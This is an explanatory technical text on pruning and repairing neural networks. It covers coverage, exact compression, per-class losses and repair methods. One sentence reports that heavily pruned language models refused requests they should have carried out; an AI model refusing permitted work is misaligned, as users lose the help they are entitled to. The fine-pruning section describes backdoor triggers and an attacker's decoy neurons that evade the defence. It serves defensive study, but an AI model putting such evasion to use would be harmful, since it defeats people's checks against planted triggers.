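Engineers remove code that serves no purpose and correct code that contains mistakes. The equivalents for a neural network are pruning, which deletes neurons or connections, and repair, which changes selected weights. Pruning can raise a coverage score without any new tests, so a higher score after pruning is not evidence that the change was safe.

### Deleting h4 and deleting h3

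No valid input can activate h4 in the four-neuron network, so deleting it doesn't change the output for any valid input. Tests A, B, C and (0.9, 0.9) cover 3 of 4 neurons before the deletion and 3 of 3 afterwards. The rise in coverage is legitimate here because no valid test could have covered h4.

The deletion does change the output for inputs outside the domain. When the faulty sensor reports (−1, −1), y falls from 1.5 to 0 and the answer changes from "positive" to "not positive". Neither answer is meaningful, so the system still has to check its inputs.

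Deleting h3 also leaves the answers to A, B and C unchanged, and it raises the coverage of those three tests from 2 of 4 to 2 of 3. But at (0.8, 0.9), y falls from 0.3 to −0.1 and the answer changes from "positive" to "not positive". Whether this change is harmful depends on the specification. The table assumes, as before, that inputs are spread evenly over the domain.

| Network | Right under the strict specification | Right under the broad one | Right under the broad one when both inputs exceed 0.6 |
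| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original, or without h4 | 95.8% | 96.2% | 76% |
| Without h3 and h4 | 100% | 92% | 50% |

Without h3 and h4, the network computes x1 − x2. Under the strict specification, h3 was the fault and deleting it fully corrects the network, but under the broad one, h3 had a useful effect that the original tests never exercised. Those tests pass in all these cases, and they reach 100% coverage once both neurons are deleted. To justify a deletion, developers need either a proof that the neuron has no effect or a requirement that its effect violates.

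### Exact compression

Serra, Kumar and Ramalingam (2020), in *Lossless Compression of Deep Neural Networks*, automate the first kind of justification. Their program uses a solver to find the highest and lowest values of each neuron's weighted sum over the declared domain. If the highest value is below zero, the neuron, like h4, never becomes active, so the program deletes it.

If the lowest value is above zero, the neuron is always active, so its ReLU never changes anything and its output is a plain weighted sum. The program can then merge it with other always-active neurons in the layer if its weights are a combination of theirs. Suppose a layer contains these two neurons, and x1 and x2 are between 0 and 1:

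```
p = ReLU(x1 + x2 + 1)
q = ReLU(2·x1 + 2·x2 + 3) = 2·p + 1
```

If a neuron in the next layer adds 3·q, the program can replace this with 6·p + 3 and delete q. Merging can lower the coverage score because it removes an always-active neuron, which any single test covers. A suite that covered 4 of 5 neurons, including q, would cover 3 of 4 after the merge, even though the network behaves as before.

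Serra and colleagues tried the program on networks that recognise handwritten digits. Some were trained with an ℓ1 penalty, which adds the sizes of the weights to the training error and so pushes many weights towards zero. Each row of the table gives averages over 31 networks, each with two hidden layers of 100 neurons.

| Strength of the penalty | Accuracy | Neurons removed, out of 200 |
| --- | --- | --- |
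| None | 98.00% | 0 |
| 0.0001 | 98.14% | 29.7 |
| 0.0005 | 97.14% | 61.6 |

The program removed nothing from the networks trained without a penalty. The domain allowed every pixel any value from 0 to 1, so the program could remove a neuron only if no image, even random static, could activate it. In the other networks, it removed only neurons that were never active. With the weaker penalty, about 29 neurons per network were always active, but the program found none that it could merge.

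*Scaling Up Exact Neural Network Compression by ReLU Stability* (Serra, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) describes a faster method that closely resembles test generation. The method runs the training data through the network and lists the neurons that were never active and those that were always active. A solver then searches for inputs that put as many of these neurons as possible into the state the data never produced, and neurons that switch come off the lists. When the solver proves that no such input remains, every neuron still listed is safe to remove or merge.

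In the example, tests A, B and C leave h3 and h4 on the list. The solver finds an input, such as (0.9, 0.9), that removes h3, then proves that no input can remove h4. A single run can therefore give a tester new tests for the reachable neurons and proofs that the others are unreachable.

On CIFAR-10 networks, this was typically 183 times faster than the earlier method. Serra and colleagues could process networks with two hidden layers of 800 neurons each or five of 100 each. They removed up to 56% of the connections from CIFAR-10 classifiers without changing the output for any input in the domain. They say the method still doesn't work for very large networks.

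*Linearity-based neural network compression* (2025) describes how to remove a neuron that always behaves linearly, even when there is no other neuron to merge it with, by connecting its inputs directly to the next layer. The network's predictions stay identical, but the new connections skip a layer, so the network may not end up with fewer weights.

### Pruning neurons that are rarely active

Developers of larger networks usually have to rely on data instead of proofs. Serra and colleagues tested skipping the solver and relying on the training data. Between 32% and 42% of the neurons looked removable, depending on the dataset. About 1% of those neurons changed state on the test set, which made them like h3 rather than h4. The true share could be higher, since the test set is also only a sample.

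Hu, Peng and colleagues (2016), in *Network Trimming*, delete neurons that are merely inactive most of the time. They score each neuron by how often it outputs zero:

```
average percentage of zeros = (zero outputs, over all images and positions) / (images × positions)
```

The method removes the neurons that score more than one standard deviation above their layer's average, retrains the network from the remaining weights, and repeats. In the made-up training data for the four-neuron network, h3 was active for 30 of 10,000 examples, so its score is 99.7%, while h1 and h2 score about 50%. The method would delete h3 right after h4.

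Deleting h3 can change an answer only when h3 is active and h1 is not. This happened in only 12 training examples (0.12%), so a test on the training data would hardly show the effect of the deletion. In the recordings from actual use, it happened in 3% of cases.

Hu and colleagues applied the method to a LeNet digit classifier and to VGG-16, in which 631 neurons output zero more than 90% of the time.

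| Network and layers pruned | Reduction in weights | Accuracy at first | Just after the last deletion | After retraining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LeNet, two layers (550 neurons cut to 319) | 3.1 times | 99.3% | 88.2% | 99.3% |
| VGG-16, two layers (4,608 cut to 1,903) | 2.6 times | 68.4% | 69.3% | 70.4% |
| VGG-16, four groups of layers at once | 1.25 times | 68.4% | 26.0% | 69.6% |

The pruned VGG-16 was more accurate than the original, but it also had extra training. Hu and colleagues would have needed to retrain the unpruned network for just as long to show that pruning caused the improvement. They warn that accuracy is hard to recover after pruning many layers at once, although retraining did recover it in the last row.

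Another common method, magnitude pruning, deletes the connections with the smallest weights, but these are not always harmless to remove. Serra and colleagues found that, when magnitude pruning and exact compression removed the same share of connections, magnitude pruning kept 18% of those that exact compression had proved harmless to remove. In the example, h4's weights are as large as those of the other neurons, so magnitude pruning would be no more likely to delete them than the others.

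### Losses that the average hides

Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, looked for damage that average accuracy doesn't show. They trained 30 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet at each level of magnitude pruning and compared them with 30 unpruned copies. For each of the 1,000 classes, they tested whether accuracy had shifted significantly relative to the overall average. They also counted the images for which the pruned networks' most common answer differed from the unpruned networks'. The last two rows are for quantisation, which keeps every weight but stores it less precisely.

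| Change to the network | Accuracy | Classes that shifted | Images with a different answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 76.7% | – | – |
| 30% of weights removed | 76.5% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% removed | 75.9% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% removed | 75.0% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% removed | 72.6% | 637 | 5,136 |
| 16-bit weights | 76.7% | 58 | 2,019 |
| 8-bit weights, fixed-point | 76.5% | 119 | 2,093 |

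Removing half the weights lowered average accuracy by less than one percentage point, but it changed the accuracy of 170 classes. Among those classes, the average loss was far larger than the average gain.

The smaller counts in the table are mostly noise. At the usual 5% significance level, about 50 of 1,000 classes would appear to shift by chance, which accounts for most of the 58 and 68. Storing a network in 16 bits barely alters it, so the 2,019 changed images in that row probably reflect differences between training runs. The increases at 70% and 90% are too large to be noise.

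The affected images were unusual. Unpruned networks classified only 40% of them correctly, compared with 77% of all test images. Hooker and colleagues asked 85 people to describe 1,230 images, roughly half of them affected. About 44% of the affected images required a fine distinction, such as between two kinds of crab, compared with 9% of the others. But 20% of the affected images had a wrong or inadequate label, compared with 9% of the others, so a changed answer wasn't always worse. Pruned networks were also more sensitive to blur, noise and fog, which matters more to a tester because these distortions don't change the correct label.

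*What Breaks Under Pruning in Smart Homes, and When?* (Zhang and Lange, 2026) reports similar patterns in language models. Zhang and Lange pruned four models that turn spoken-style requests into commands for household devices, trained them further, and tested them on more than 19,500 requests. Models that use all their weights for every token tolerated a little pruning and then deteriorated sharply. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token, tolerated much more. The pruned models lost specific details before they lost the general intent of a request, and heavy pruning made some of them refuse requests they should have carried out.

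Changing a network can also have benefits that a benchmark score does not show. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) reports that deleting attention heads chosen with a language benchmark preserved the score on that benchmark and substantially reduced how much memorised text the models reproduced. The choice of heads mattered. In one experiment with GPT-2-XL, deleting random heads instead cut accuracy from 61% to 20%.

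### Fine-pruning against hidden triggers

Developers sometimes delete neurons that are inactive on ordinary data, because an attacker's hidden trigger may work through them. An ordinary test suite would show these neurons as coverage gaps. *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) deletes such neurons and then briefly retrains the network on clean data.

Liu and colleagues tested this on networks that recognise faces, spoken digits and traffic signs, where the triggers were a particular pair of sunglasses, a noise pattern and a sticky note on the sign. They ran clean inputs through each network, recorded each neuron's average activation in the last convolutional layer (a layer of filters), and deleted the least active neurons first. The triggers stopped working reliably only after 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons had been deleted. When they stopped deleting neurons at a 4% loss of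 accuracy, the triggers' success rates had fallen from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech and from 98% to 35% for signs.

An attacker who expects this defence can get around it. The attacker prunes the network first, trains the trigger into the remaining neurons, and then puts the deleted neurons back as decoys, with constants low enough to keep them inactive. The defender's program deletes the decoys and leaves the trigger intact. On the face network, pruning did not affect the trigger until accuracy had dropped below 23%.

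Retraining alone has the opposite weakness, because it doesn't adjust the weights of the trigger's neurons if clean data never activate them. It fails to revive dead neurons for the same reason. But the decoy attack makes the trigger share neurons with ordinary inputs, so retraining can adjust those neurons' weights. The table gives the triggers' success rates under each defence.

| Network | Attack | No defence | Retraining only | Fine-pruning |
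| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faces | Ordinary | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| | With decoys | 99.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Speech | Ordinary | 77.0% | 43.5% | 2.0% |
| | With decoys | 78.0% | 52.0% | 0% |
| Traffic signs | Ordinary | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% |
| | With decoys | 89.9% | 41.9% | 36.6% |

Fine-pruning reduced accuracy on clean inputs by at most 0.2 percentage points. But the traffic-sign trigger still worked about a third of the time afterward, and Liu and colleagues can't guarantee that fine-pruning would stop every attack.

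Fine-pruning would also delete h3 if the clean data contained no pair of high readings, because a neuron that stays inactive on clean data could respond to either a trigger or a rare but valid input. Liu and colleagues report only overall accuracy, which could easily stay high even if the network began to fail on a rare case. The defence makes most sense when the network comes from an untrusted source and the clean data include the rare conditions that matter.

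### How repair works

A repair program starts with inputs that the network gets wrong. *Arachne* (2019) presents a method that first identifies the weights most likely to be responsible for the failures, then searches for better values for them. Candidate values score higher if they correct the failing inputs and preserve correct answers on a sample of other inputs. According to *NeuRecover* (2022), Arachne narrows the search to weights connected to the final layer because adjusting tens of thousands of weights at once would take too much computation.

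In the four-neuron example, the network fails the strict specification on the input (0.8, 0.9), where h2 is 0.1 and h3 is 0.2. A small change in a neuron's weight in y changes y in proportion to that neuron's activation, so h3's weight has the most influence and is the main suspect. Reducing it from 2 to 0.5 gives y = −0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0, which is correctly "not positive", and tests A, B and C still pass.

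But the network is still wrong at (0.85, 0.9), where y = −0.05 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.075. The program has corrected one example of the fault but not others. Only a weight of exactly zero gives the right answer everywhere, and that has the same effect as deleting h3.

Under the broad specification, the failing input is (0.7, 0.7), and changing only the last layer can't fix it. It has the same hidden activations as test C, so any change to the last layer that makes (0.7, 0.7) "positive" also makes C "positive". A repair would have to change an earlier weight, such as h3's constant, and that can break correct answers elsewhere, as it did after retraining.

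Other methods also limit the damage. NeuRecover uses earlier versions of the network, saved during training, to find weights that have since become harmful. According to *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems* (2025), PRDNN looks for the smallest change to a single layer. *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* (2026) groups PRDNN with methods that use solvers to get stronger guarantees, and notes that retraining isn't guaranteed to repair a specific defect. But a guarantee for the listed failures doesn't extend to similar unlisted inputs, as (0.85, 0.9) illustrates.

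### Repair compared with retraining

*A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Mo and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison. It tests 16 repair methods on five image classifiers, from LeNet-5 to a network with 249 layers. The study used separate data for repair and for the final test. Six methods adjust the whole network, mostly by retraining it on added or selected data. The others change selected layers or neurons.

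| What the method changes | Wrong answers corrected | Tests newly broken | Relative change in accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The whole network | 14.8% | 1.9% | +0.17% |
| Selected layers | 6.0% | 0.9% | −0.50% |
| Selected neurons | 7.3% | 1.7% | −1.01% |

The first column is a share of the wrong answers and the second is a share of all tests, so the two aren't directly comparable. Editable Training, one of the whole-network methods, corrected 36% of the wrong answers and broke 12% of the tests. These figures appear to come from a network with 65.5% accuracy. On 10,000 test images, the method would then have corrected about 1,260 answers and broken about 1,240, for almost no net gain.

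The averages also make the whole-network methods look better than they are. You et al. seem to have left out the five cases in which a method lowered accuracy by more than 10%, all of which involved whole-network methods. Of the 63 remaining cases, the method corrected more than 5% of the wrong answers without reducing accuracy in only 11. Ten of those used whole-network methods, so retraining still looks like the better choice for ordinary mistakes.

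No method was best on every measure. HUDD, which retrains on examples similar to typical failures, did well on accuracy but made the networks more vulnerable to adversarial examples. Most methods also did worse on larger networks. Apricot corrected more than 70% of LeNet-5's mistakes but only 2.6% of those of an 18-layer ResNet, and Arachne corrected 0.3% of mistakes on the largest network. Arachne was much faster, though, taking 19 minutes on CIFAR-10, compared with nearly 7 hours for HUDD and 227 hours for Apricot.

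*Where Does a Weight-Editing Agent Help?* (2026) reports a much better result for direct editing. An AI agent diagnosed and repaired two image classifiers with deliberately introduced faults, such as flipped filters or rotated inputs. When it knew a fault existed, it succeeded in 41 of 42 runs. On the five kinds of fault that its library of ready-made scripts didn't cover, it beat fine-tuning (further training of the existing network) every time, and fine-tuning often made the classifier worse.

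The two studies probably disagree because they concern different faults. A flipped filter can be fixed exactly by flipping it back, but a network that confuses cats with dogs has no single wrong weight. The agent also did less well when it didn't know whether anything was wrong. It missed four small faults, reporting that they were absent, though each lowered accuracy by 1.4 to 2.6 percentage points. When one classifier had two faults, the agent never found both, but undoing one could restore more than 90% of the lost accuracy. A repaired classifier can therefore score well and still have a second fault.

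### Checks to repeat after a change

After any change, developers should treat the result as a new version of the network and check it again.

| Check | Reason to repeat it |
| --- | --- |
| All existing tests, compared one by one | A repair can break as many answers as it corrects |
| Old and new answers on recordings from use | A difference reveals inputs like (0.8, 0.9), even without labels |
| Accuracy in each important condition | Deleting h3 costs 4 points overall under the broad specification, but 26 when both inputs exceed 0.6 |
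| Adversarial examples and hidden triggers | Retraining can weaken robustness, and pruning can leave a trigger intact |
| Coverage | The list of neurons is different, and retraining can make others active or inactive |
| Proofs about neurons and outputs | If retraining raised h4's constant from −0.5 to 0.1, the input (0, 0) would activate it |
| Activation monitors | Stored patterns and ranges describe the old network |

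Exact compression needs the fewest new checks, because proofs about the outputs still hold within the same domain. Developers should still rerun the tests, since the compression program may contain a bug. Merging neurons also changes the order of the arithmetic, so rounding can move an output across the borderline if it was already very close. If developers later expand the declared domain, the solver has to confirm every deletion again.

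For other changes, developers may not have to redo every proof from scratch. *MUC-G4* (2025) describes a method for verifying compressed networks incrementally. It extracts small sets of contradictory constraints, each ruling out many combinations of neuron states, and uses them to skip cases in the remaining search.
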